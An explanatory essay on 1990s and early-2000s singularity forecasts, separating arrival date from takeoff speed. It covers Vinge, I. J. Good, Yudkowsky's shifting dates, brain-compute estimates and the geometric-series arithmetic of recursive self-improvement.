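# Soon or Sudden: How Early Singularity Forecasts Mixed Arrival Date with Takeoff Speed

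## What is the difference between an arrival date and a takeoff speed?

The technological singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that forecasters expect to follow. The word has other senses, but this is roughly the one that a small circle of programmers, academics and science-fiction readers debated on Internet mailing lists in the 1990s and early 2000s. Some of them claimed that superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, would arrive both soon and suddenly. These two claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true while the other is false.

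Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Bill, are writing in 2000, and both expect a machine as capable as a human in 2010. Ann expects superintelligence four days later, while Bill expects it in 2035, after 25 years of steady improvement. They agree on the arrival date, but their estimates of how long takeoff will last differ by a factor of more than two thousand. A third forecaster, Carol, expects no human-level machine until 2060 but, like Ann, thinks superintelligence will follow within four days. She and Ann agree on takeoff speed, but their arrival dates are fifty years apart.

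### The terms

The *arrival date* is the calendar time at which a forecaster expects human-level AI, and with it the start of a takeoff. Many writers now call it a timeline. The *takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and *takeoff speed* is how long that passage takes, whatever year it begins. Although it is called a speed, forecasters quote it as a duration. The distinction between arrival and takeoff is standard in current teaching. For example, *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates the question of when transformative AI might arrive from the question of what happens afterward.

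The date of superintelligence is the arrival date plus the length of the takeoff, so a single year for "the singularity" determines neither the arrival date nor the takeoff length. Bill forecasts superintelligence by 2035, but so could someone who expected human-level AI in December 2034 and a takeoff of one month. If a forecaster says only that the singularity will happen in a certain year, it may also be unclear whether human-level AI or superintelligence is meant to arrive that year. Those two dates are four days apart in Ann's forecast and twenty-five years apart in Bill's.

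The idea of a takeoff rests on an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

People on the mailing lists proposed that a *seed AI* would start the feedback loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a twenty-year-old self-taught programmer, described the idea in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). The seed AI would begin "dumber than human" but able to redesign itself to be more intelligent, and would keep using the intelligence it gained to redesign itself until it passed human ability. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat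 whose rules of thumb could modify other rules of thumb, including the ones doing the modifying.

Neither the idea of an intelligence explosion nor that of a seed AI specifies how fast a takeoff would be. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restated Good's thesis years later: a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and so on until one vastly exceeded human intelligence. If that took ten rounds of redesign, the takeoff would last ten days at a day per round and twenty years at two years per round. Both would be intelligence explosions in Good's sense, so the case for a sudden takeoff has to include some reason to think that the rounds would be short. According to *Singularity Analysis*, an early essay on seed AI, the improvement can also stall, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels", in which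 case human-level AI would arrive with no takeoff after it.

Takeoff speed also depends on the chosen endpoint, so two people can agree on the same growth curve and still report different speeds. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design document from 2001, Yudkowsky passed on a suggestion that "transhuman" should mean three or four times human computing capacity and "superintelligence" a hundred or a thousand times. If capacity doubles every month, a machine that starts at human level becomes transhuman within two months and superintelligent in about seven to ten.

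### Hard and soft

In a conference talk in September 2005, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, described two possible speeds for the transition through the singularity (Vinge 2005). A *soft takeoff* takes years, and people might not agree on when it began or ended. A *hard takeoff* takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and comes "without obvious precursors".

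Vinge listed Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Hans Moravec's *Robot* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* under soft takeoff. Under hard takeoff he listed only Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a 1983 magazine story that Bear later expanded into a novel. Vinge's 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, had already cited Bear for a picture of the major changes happening "in a matter of hours". Vinge also took the hard version seriously, calling it plausible, perhaps even likely, and Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary already had an entry for it. The glossary defines a hard takeoff as going from "prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence" to superintelligence in days or hours. By that definition, a hard takeoff can start while the machine is still below human level, in which case the machine passes human level on the way up, possibly within an afternoon.

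Vinge was nervous about any singularity. The closest precedent he could find was the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, which was bad for most other animals. He saw many reasons for hope if the takeoff was soft, but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" if it was hard. A hard takeoff would look more like a natural disaster than a social or technological change. It would come with about as much warning as an avalanche or an earthquake, and rational preparation for it was quite possibly impossible. He thought one could start as the side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that nobody quite intended, or as the climax of an arms race.

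Vinge's remedy was to steer towards a soft takeoff. He favoured intelligence amplification, which uses technology to make people smarter, because amplified researchers might keep up with events as the runaway approached. He conceded that this might not slow the transition at all. He also reported an objection from his friend Mike Gannis that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that machines built from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted the point, and in a later talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he added that extreme amplification would not be especially safe either if it came abruptly. He feared an abrupt transition, whichever technology produced it and whatever year it came.

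Later writers have drawn the line between hard and soft takeoff in different places. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the web forum that Yudkowsky founded, counts minutes to months as hard and years or decades as soft. CeSIA counts hours or days as fast and months or years as slow, so a three-month takeoff is hard on one scale and slow on the other. The boundary that best fits the early arguments lies between months and years. On that definition, a hard takeoff lasts hours to months and gives little warning, while a soft one lasts years or decades and has visible intermediate stages.

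Those definitions, like Vinge's, tie a takeoff's duration to how much warning people get, but the two can in principle vary independently. CeSIA distinguishes speed, which is how quickly capability grows, from continuity, which is how closely that growth follows a trend people could have predicted. A takeoff could be fast but follow a smooth, foreseeable curve, or it could last for years and include a few jumps that nobody predicted. Vinge's hard takeoff is both fast and unexpected. Most of what he disliked about it comes from the lack of warning, though a very short takeoff leaves little time to act even when there is a warning.

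### Soon or late, sudden or gradual

Forecasts can differ in arrival date (soon or late) and takeoff speed (slow or fast), which gives four kinds. The boundary between soon and late is arbitrary, but 2030 is convenient because Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Dan's forecast is the fourth kind, with Carol's date and Bill's pace.

| | Sudden takeoff (hours to months) | Gradual takeoff (years or decades) |
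|---|---|---|
| **Soon** (arrival by 2030) | Ann: human-level AI in 2010, superintelligence four days later | Bill: human-level AI in 2010, superintelligence in 2035 |
| **Late** (arrival after 2030) | Carol: human-level AI in 2060, superintelligence four days later | Dan: human-level AI in 2060, superintelligence in 2085 |

Bill expects a gradual takeoff and Carol a sudden one, yet Bill expects superintelligence twenty-five years earlier. A gradual takeoff can still come soon, so someone who finds Ann's four-day takeoff absurd does not yet have a reason to worry less about 2010. Vinge belongs in both columns of the top row because he still held to his arrival window in 2010 and had treated both speeds as plausible in 2005.

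Forecasts of arrival date and takeoff speed are also tested at different times. If 2011 begins and no machine can do what a human can, Ann and Bill were both wrong about the arrival date. But Ann's forecast of a four-day takeoff can't be tested until human-level AI exists. She can move her arrival date from 2010 to 2060, which gives her the same forecast as Carol, without changing her view of takeoff speed.

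Survey questions about takeoff have the same conditional form. In one survey of AI experts, quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software*, respondents had to assume that human-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist" before estimating the probability of a hard takeoff. The assumption included no year, so a respondent who expected the machine in 2020 and one who expected it in 2200 could give the same answer.

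A missed arrival date is not evidence for or against a claim about takeoff speed. Evidence about speed has to come from elsewhere, such as an account of how self-improvement would work. Vinge's phrase about precursors makes a speed claim even harder to test, because someone who expects a takeoff without warning also expects the years before it to look ordinary, and so learns very little from an ordinary year.

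### The lists and the Institute

Most of the early argument took place by email. During the 1990s the Extropy Institute, which promoted a technological optimism called extropianism, ran the Extropians mailing list. Kane, in *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects from cryonics to Mars, and lists notable members including Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Hal Finney, Marvin Minsky and Kurzweil. In September 1998 the list held a two-week debate on the singularity, and Vinge took part. The surviving selection, *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), also contains two posts by Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen a week earlier.

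In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate list for *singularitarians*, people who meant to bring the singularity about deliberately. He repeated three complaints about the Extropians, that they said too little about what to do now, had nobody with the resources to do it, and wrote too many poor posts. In the charter, he promised to pursue the singularity "as fast as possible" and sent philosophical questions back to the parent list. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to several lists on 1 January 2000, set a *target date*, a year by which the group wanted to finish. Yudkowsky warned that this was not the year he thought most likely. Even the question of arrival date therefore has two versions that readers can confuse, the year a group is aiming for and the year it expects.

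Two institutions followed within months. The first message went out on SL4, another mailing list, on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On 27 July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology people could contemplate without alarm. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance", and SL4 was for those who had reached the top. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and it preferred advanced topics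 to going over the basics again. Anyone reading it now can therefore expect posters to leave many premises unstated.

Readers now find much of this record through mirrors. *The Plan to Singularity* and *Singularity Analysis* are both on a mirror of old text files, and the 1999 announcement is in a third-party copy of the Extropians archive. Wei Dai, a regular on both lists, keeps a mirror of the SL4 site. Most of the links inside the Extropians messages are dead.

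The copies need some care. The mirrored *Plan* is a version that Yudkowsky last modified in April 2001, and it opens with his warning that the founding of the Institute had made much of it obsolete. In *Creating Friendly AI*, the entry for "hard takeoff" links to a web domain that the Institute began to use only in 2013, so somebody edited the entry long after 2001, though probably just to repair the link. The charter of the singularitarian list gives the list's launch as Sunday, 11 March 1999, and Timelines repeats that date, but 11 March was a Thursday that year. Yudkowsky's covering message, sent on 5 April, gives the launch as still to come on 11 April, which was a Sunday.

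## Which dates did early singularitarians give, and on what evidence?

Most dates given on the lists fell between 2005 and 2030, and most came from the same kind of comparison. A forecaster estimated how much computing a human brain does, extended the trend in computer hardware, and picked the year when machines would catch up. Computing power was then doubling about every eighteen months, or growing roughly tenfold every five years, so underestimating the brain by a factor of ten would put the date about five years too early. Estimates of the brain differed by far more than a factor of ten.

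### Vinge's window

In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA symposium that March, Vinge observed that hardware had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for a few decades. On that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already. Because a forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated every year without ever being proved wrong, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted an earlier such forecast by Good, who had thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which had seven years left in 1993.

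The hardware trend gives a date only when combined with an estimate of the brain's computing power, and Vinge reported that experts' estimates varied widely. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which might make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, a thousandfold gap would close by about 2007 and a ten-billionfold gap by about 2042. Vinge thought that if the largest estimate was right, the singularity might never come, because hardware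 progress could level off first.

Counted from 1992, Moravec's range runs from 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window. Damien Broderick's popular book on the singularity also tied dates to estimates of the brain's computing power. *Excerpts from The Spike* puts human emulation between 2005 and 2030 if devices a hundred or a thousand times better than existing hardware could mimic the mind. If the brain processes information inside individual cells, emulation would need far more computing power and arrive later.

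The match between the two ranges is awkward for Vinge. He expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Moravec's range covers only hardware, so if hardware caught up with the brain near the end of that range, a deadline of 2030 would leave no time for the software.

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993, with later notes) includes a 2003 note in which Vinge says he still thought his range of dates reasonable. It also gives what he considered the strongest argument against a singularity, that people might build the hardware but never learn to organise it. He offered a "semi-whimsical" law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. A thousandfold gain in hardware would then improve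 software only three times as much as a tenfold gain. He gave no evidence for the law, but it shows that hardware trends are weak evidence for a date if software improves at its own rate.

By 2010 computers had passed a thousand trillion operations a second. Vinge kept his dates and told an AI conference that the world still seemed on track with "the hardware side" of Moravec's picture. Hardware was the part of the forecast he could check, because it had a measurable trend.

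### Yudkowsky's 2008

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians list who would turn 83 in 2035, wrote that Yudkowsky's web pages had given him some hope of living to see the singularity. He recalled that the date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, before he would have retired or paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that he should not count on escaping the mortgage, since the range still went up to 2020. Yudkowsky also called 2025 "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date and gave four reasons for the shift in dates.

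His main reason was that he thought he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power to do it.

He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. The brain's components run at only about 200 cycles a second, so it has to do an enormous number of things in parallel to finish a thought in reasonable time. He compared this to running a spreadsheet on a processor that slow, which would also take massively parallel hardware even though the sums are modest. A fast computer could do the same steps one after another with far less total computing power.

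His remaining reasons were that nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of singularity ideas had moved much faster than he expected, and that he was now asking a different question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, but now he asked when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity.

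The revised brain estimate alone is enough to produce the new date. The next day, in a second *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he described his older estimate as 10^17 operations a second, with machines reaching it in 2025. Cutting that by three or four orders of magnitude leaves 10^14 or 10^13, and at five years per tenfold gain, machines would get there fifteen to twenty years earlier, between 2005 and 2010. The spreadsheet analogy is a reason to think that a count of the brain's operations overstates what a computer would need, but it provides no way to measure by how much. Yudkowsky did not show how he arrived at three or four orders of magnitude.

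Another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked him for a write-up, evidence and preferably some peer review. He answered that he was not making a career out of the argument, and that his responsibility was to pick the argument that seemed best and make his best guess from it. When she asked where the project plans were, he said he had claimed only to think he knew how to build the AI. He had not written the method down, sketched an architecture, raised the money or hired anyone. The Institute was still waiting for its tax exemption, and engineers could not start until he had worked out the design in more detail. His main reason for expecting the singularity around 2008 was therefore a design that nobody else could inspect.

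Changing the question gives no evidence about the future. Someone who must act before an event needs to plan for an early date to be safe, just as a traveller allows for a train leaving on time even if it usually runs late. To the extent that 2008 was chosen this way, it was a planning date, and could be sensible even if the most likely year was later.

Yudkowsky had settled on 2008 long before he gave these reasons. On 5 October 1997, in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (Yudkowsky, 1997), he named it as the most probable year, using his "oddest calculating method yet". He reckoned that between 1980 and 1995 the estimated date had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier for every year that passed. If that trend continued, the estimate in year *t* would be 2035 − (*t* − 1980), which equals *t* halfway through 2007, so the singularity would arrive in about 2008. He found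 the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta".

Hal Finney, a programmer and one of the list's regulars, doubted that anybody in 1980 had predicted 2035. In a follow-up under the same title (Yudkowsky, 1997), Yudkowsky attributed the figure to Moravec. He had lent out his books and was working from memory, and he said the prediction might date from 1984. In that case the predicted date drifted fifteen years in eleven years rather than in fifteen, which brings the meeting point forward to 2005 or 2006. A line through two remembered points cannot support a forecast to the year, and Yudkowsky did not claim much for it.

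The exchange also casts doubt on the sequence Fehlinger remembered. In 1997 Yudkowsky treated 2035 as Moravec's number, so Fehlinger may have been recalling a date that Yudkowsky had reported but never held. The 1997 message in which Yudkowsky gave 2008 also gave 2025 as the year by which the singularity would certainly have happened. A 1996 essay had already given 2021. His estimates did move earlier overall, but the steps from 2035 to 2025 to 2008 come partly from treating other people's dates, latest dates and most likely dates as the same thing.

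Finney's broader objection, similar to Platt's, was that the singularity always seemed to be twenty or thirty years away, as AI had been since the 1950s. He thought people can guess at the next ten years, have no real idea beyond twenty, and tend to predict wonders just beyond the period they can foresee. Yudkowsky replied that the early AI forecasts had been wildly optimistic, whereas his extrapolated from past rates of progress, and he asked how safe a date 2008 was. The second part of his reply is fair, because a forecast eleven years out does not fit Finney's pattern and its author would probably live to be held to it.

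A year after the exchange with Fehlinger, somebody on the list asked whether Yudkowsky still expected a hard takeoff in 2006. In *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he replied that he did not recall predicting that, and now gave a range of 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". He gave no reasons this time, and did not say whether he still expected a hard takeoff.

### Projections, deadlines and targets

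Yudkowsky's other dates from this period are harder to interpret because many of them were not forecasts. In September 1999 he told the Extropians that AI was due in "2020 CRNS". He explained in *Re: Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that the letters stood for Current Rate No Singularity. He thought AI researchers would take until 2020 if he was not running things, and he wanted to have it done by 2005.

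*The Plan to Singularity* gives CRNS dates for a list of technologies. A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace, nobody intervened, and none of the other technologies on the list had come into play. Yudkowsky put AI at 2020 and the uploading of human minds into computers at 2040. For nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines molecule by molecule, he started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, as predicting 2015. After adjusting for later news, he gave a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, with a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after a series of reported breakthroughs and large investments. He described all of these dates as his own best guesses and did not derive the one for AI.

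Yudkowsky used CRNS dates to find deadlines. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to nuclear war or to a war with nanotechnological weapons, which could kill everyone. AI therefore had to come first, but at current rates it would arrive ten years too late. He thought money and effort could speed up AI considerably, so a determined project might gain those ten years. He put uploading thirty years behind nanotechnology and thought it much harder to accelerate, so he ruled it out as a way to get ahead of nanotechnology. He therefore set a target of 2005 to 2010 for a finished AI. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave the target simply as 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

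That reasoning gives three different dates for AI. The *projection* is 2020, the *deadline* is about 2010, when nanotechnology might arrive, and the *target* is a year between 2005 and 2010, before the deadline. The projection estimates when AI would arrive without intervention if the world survived that long. Yudkowsky expected that, without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world first.

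Yudkowsky's deadline for AI moved earlier because he feared that nanotechnology would arrive first. In the part of the *Plan* that deals with that possibility, he wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline looked increasingly like 2005. Making it in time was "not impossible, but it's damned tenuous". No one had found AI any easier to build, but a reader who saw only the years would have thought the forecast was getting more optimistic.

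Yudkowsky had also published a date that was purely a wish. In October 1999, he posted a "hoped-for timeline" under the subject *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999). In it, nothing much happens until 2007, and the Institute starts its seed AI on 8 January 2008. The timeline uses the eighth because of an invented custom, Planetary Computing Day, on which the world donates its spare computing power to a charity on the eighth of each month.

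| When Yudkowsky wrote | Date | What kind of date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 2008, by 2025 at the latest | Forecast | Drift of earlier estimates |
| September 1999 | 2020 | Projection without his own project | Personal judgement |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | Hope | None |
| January 2000 | 2005 to 2010 | Target | Beating nanotechnology |
| January 2001 | Around 2008, up to 2020 | Forecast mixed with planning date | The four reasons |
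| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast | None given |

### Pricing an engineer

In January 2003 Dani Eder proposed on SL4 that the singularity could be dated by comparing costs, since it would follow once computing power became cheaper than brain power for general design work. His message survives in a reply by Michael LaTorra, who posted as mike99, titled *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI* ("the end of the world as we know it") (mike99, 2003).

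He took the brain to be equivalent to somewhere between 100 and 100,000 teraflops, a teraflop being a trillion arithmetic operations a second. A computer that worked around the clock at the rate of one human design engineer would, he estimated, be worth about $3 million. Dividing the value of the machine by the number of teraflops it needs gives the price at which it pays for itself:

- $3 million ÷ 100 teraflops = $30,000 per teraflop
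- $3 million ÷ 100,000 teraflops = $30 per teraflop

Eder thought the market would reach the higher price in five years and the lower one in twenty. He added seven years for people to put the machines to useful work, which gave a range of 2015 to 2030.

The range of dates is wide only because Eder's estimate of the brain's computing power spans a factor of a thousand. That becomes a thousandfold difference in price, which takes fifteen years to cover if prices fall tenfold every five years. His $3 million figure matters much less. If it were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, his dates would move by two or three years.

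LaTorra found this kind of analysis reasonable but thought the inputs were too uncertain to help much in setting a date. He particularly doubted the seven-year allowance for deployment, since the coming machines might become useful much faster than personal computers had. His example was a 1,000-chip computer that researchers had used to reinvent patented electronic circuits through a process modelled on natural selection. Without the allowance, Eder's range becomes 2008 to 2023.

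A pseudonymous poster had done a similar calculation two years earlier and found that the crossover had already happened. In *RE: Whats in store for 2008?* (nde_plume, 2001), the poster started with Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second for the brain, equal to Eder's lowest, and then discounted it. The poster assumed that an engineer works about 20 per cent of the hours in a week, spends perhaps half of that time on engineering, and uses perhaps 10 per cent of the brain for conscious thought. The poster halved the result because people can't work on several tasks at once, and halved it again because the brain evolved for "picking berries, and spearing rabbits". That left 2.5 × 10^11 useful operations a second. An engineer paid $80,000 a year therefore supplied about 100 trillion operations per dollar, while a $500 Pentium board that ran for three years supplied about 180 trillion.

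The two posters started from the same estimate of the brain but reached crossover dates at least seven years apart. Several of the discounts are guesses, and rejecting the 10 per cent figure for conscious thought would delay the crossover by about five years. The poster who applied them called cheap computing power only "a precondition for the singularity". AI software, in this poster's view, was so far behind the hardware, with so many unsolved problems, that guessing when a machine could replace an engineer was "a crap shoot".

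### Software as the limit

Yudkowsky agreed that software would determine the arrival date. In 1997 he had said that the Web already had more than enough power to "wake up", if only people knew how to program it. In April 2001 he argued on SL4, in *Human-level software crossover date* (Yudkowsky, 2001), that brains and AIs were so different in design that comparing their hardware was not of much use. Since software would be the limiting factor, he thought it was more interesting to ask how much software the brain contains.

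He tried to answer it by estimating how much of the genome describes the brain. If 2 per cent of the genome is useful, and 30 per cent of that specifies the brain's organisation, then about 20 million base pairs, or 5 megabytes, describe the brain. The cortex has about 100 areas, each with about six subdivisions called maps, and he guessed that each map has about 40 working parts. That makes some 25,000 parts, with around 200 bytes of genetic instructions for each. A programmer who wanted to match this would have to build roughly 25,000 components, grouped into about 600 major subprojects.

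His figures for running the software were also low, at about 4 × 10^11 instructions a second, hundreds of thousands of times less than his old estimate of 10^17. About 400 of the Pentium boards in the previous calculation could have supplied that much. If he was right, there was already enough hardware for AI, so forecasters could no longer use hardware to predict when it would arrive.

The software estimate could not provide a date either. Yudkowsky's figure of 25,000 components assumed that the programmers knew exactly what they were doing, and nobody did. He then withdrew most of the analogy to the brain, because he thought that an AI might need 15 to 40 major systems where the brain has 100, and that the brain gave little guidance on the finer details. The message contains no year, despite its title. To get one, he would have needed to know how fast researchers were learning what to write,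 and there was no curve showing that.

This also weakens his own argument from three months earlier. If software is the limit, cutting the estimate of the brain's computing power by three or four orders of magnitude does not bring AI fifteen or twenty years closer. It only means that sufficient hardware will exist for longer before the software is ready. Of his four reasons for 2008, the unwritten design then bears most directly on the date.

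### When it starts and how long it lasts

Every input to these forecasts, such as the speed of chips, the price of a teraflop and the computing power of a brain, concerns the period before a takeoff. These inputs help to estimate when a machine might match a person, but not how quickly that machine would then improve. Vinge's annotated essay gives the same arrival window for a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours and a soft one of "decades, perhaps more than a century". If the transition began in 2030, it could be over that year or still going on in 2130.

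Vinge's window depends slightly on takeoff speed. He was dating the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which he had little doubt people could build "shortly thereafter" once they had human-level AI. If the step from human-level AI took ten years, his event would come ten years after human-level AI. The hardware trend gives no reason to expect a short wait, so he had to assume one.

Eder's method predicted when the hardware would arrive, so he allowed seven years for people to put cheap computers to use. Those seven years could also be mistaken for the length of a takeoff, but he did not derive them from anything about machines improving themselves. A takeoff of a day or of thirty years could follow his date.

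The dates in the *Plan* depend on a short takeoff but are not evidence for one. Yudkowsky believed in a short takeoff for other reasons. He wanted the full singularity, not just a seed AI, to come before nanotechnology. A seed AI finished in 2010 could achieve that only if it became superintelligent almost immediately. With a takeoff of twenty-five years, the project would have had to reach human-level AI by 1985 to have superintelligence by 2010.

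When these writers did discuss speed, they brought in other facts. In the hoped-for timeline, the seed AI breaks through its last bottleneck at nine in the morning and completes the singularity by two in the afternoon, because the Institute has a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement. In the 1997 message that proposed 2008, Yudkowsky also said that the Web, once it had woken up, might need much less than two weeks to reach the singularity if any protein synthesis machines were connected to it. That claim depends on what equipment an AI could get, and would be equally true or false whether the AI arrived in 2008 or 2050.

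The poster who priced an engineer in 2001 also treated arrival date and takeoff speed as separate questions. nde_plume concluded that computers were already cheap enough but doubted that the singularity would be quick, because an AI that designed a better chip in a day would still have to wait for people to re-equip the chip factory.

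## Why did they expect a sudden takeoff, and did the argument need a date?

They expected a sudden takeoff because they thought machines would take over the research that improves machines. Faster computers don't make human researchers think faster, but an AI that designs better computers or better AI software also speeds up its own thinking, so each advance could shorten the wait for the next. The argument did not need a date, because it describes what happens once a machine can do the research, whether that is in 2005 or 2105.

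### Good's explosion

In the IBM research lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an explosion would then "clearly occur". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), restated the argument for the ultraintelligent machine, which by definition is better than people at designing machines.

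That establishes one round of improvement. An explosion requires many, with each machine designing a better one by a worthwhile margin and without taking much longer than the round before. Good gave no argument for the later rounds. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all of their successors and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Without some idea of how the later machines would work, he could not estimate how long each would take to build.

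Good came closest to a claim about speed when he discussed cost. He thought a machine of ordinary human intellect would be uneconomical to build, but that at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. If the price of computing halves every two years, the budget for the human-level machine would buy the ultraintelligent one two years later, even without feedback from self-improvement. Good did not do this calculation, but his remark suggests that the gap between human level and ultraintelligence is small, regardless of when machines reach human level.

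Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century was separate from his argument that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. In the full sentence, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he gives the intelligence explosion as his reason for saying that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, but he gives no reason for choosing the twentieth century.

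### Two years, one year, six months

By November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, had put numbers on the feedback loop in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He considered what happens to the growth of computing speed when AIs do the research. Papworth (2005) copied out the opening in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

Yudkowsky starts from the familiar trend, in which computers become twice as fast every two years. He then ties the trend to labour instead of the calendar, so that a doubling takes two years of research. Finally he measures that labour by the researcher's own experience of time, which he calls "subjective" years. A researcher who thinks twice as fast then does two years of work in one calendar year. Once AIs as capable as human researchers take over, they need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast and need one year for the second,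 six months for the third and three months for the fourth. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years.

In a message to the Extropians list that November, Yudkowsky stated the result as a rule that computer power goes to infinity "four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". The rule measures time from that event and includes no calendar year. Real machines would hit physical limits long before infinity, so the four years are better read as the time within which growth would reach those limits.

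The sum works for other numbers too. Suppose the first doubling takes *d* years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. The total is

T = d + dr + dr² + dr³ + …

Everything after the first term is *r* times the whole sum, so T = d + rT, which gives

T = d / (1 − r).

This holds only if *r* is less than 1, because otherwise the rounds never get shorter and the total has no finite value.

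The ratio *r* depends on how fast the work gets harder. Each doubling of speed halves the time a given amount of work takes, so if each doubling needs *g* times as much work as the last, r = g/2. Yudkowsky's essay assumes that every doubling takes the same two subjective years, so *g* is 1 and *r* is 0.5. The table keeps the first doubling at two years and varies the later ones. Ten doublings make a machine about a thousand times faster, one of the thresholds for superintelligence proposed in *Creating Friendly AI*.

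| Ratio *r* | Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The same | Just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times as much | 9 years | 10 years |
| 0.95 | 1.9 times as much | 16 years | 40 years |
| 1 | Twice as much | 20 years | No finite end |

A takeoff can therefore last four years or forty, depending on a number that Yudkowsky assumed rather than measured. Its length also depends on the doubling time *d*. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, replied to the November message that the doubling time was eighteen months, not two years, which cuts the total from four years to three.

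Four years is also too long for a hard takeoff, defined here as one that takes hours to months. Changing *r* cannot make the takeoff hard, because the total is never shorter than the first doubling, so the first doubling would have to be much shorter. The growth does become sudden near the end, since every doubling after the third falls within the last six months. But the machines spend the first two years working at human speed, which would give people plenty of notice.

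### Where 2021 came from

The essay does give a year, but it comes from a separate calculation, the same comparison of hardware trends with the brain that most forecasters on the lists used. With Yudkowsky's numbers, computers match the brain in 2021. The date depends on how many doublings separate current machines from the brain:

arrival year = current year + doubling time × log₂(brain's speed ÷ current computers' speed)

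If the brain were a thousand times more powerful than he assumed, computers would need ten more doublings to match it, which would happen in 2041. The takeoff would still last four years. The doubling time is the only number the two calculations share, and a rate alone does not determine the year.

As the passage is worded, the machines reach human equivalence in 2021 and the four years begin then, so computing power would go to infinity in 2025. A reader who remembered only "Singularity, 2021" would have merged the two calculations and dated the singularity four years too early.

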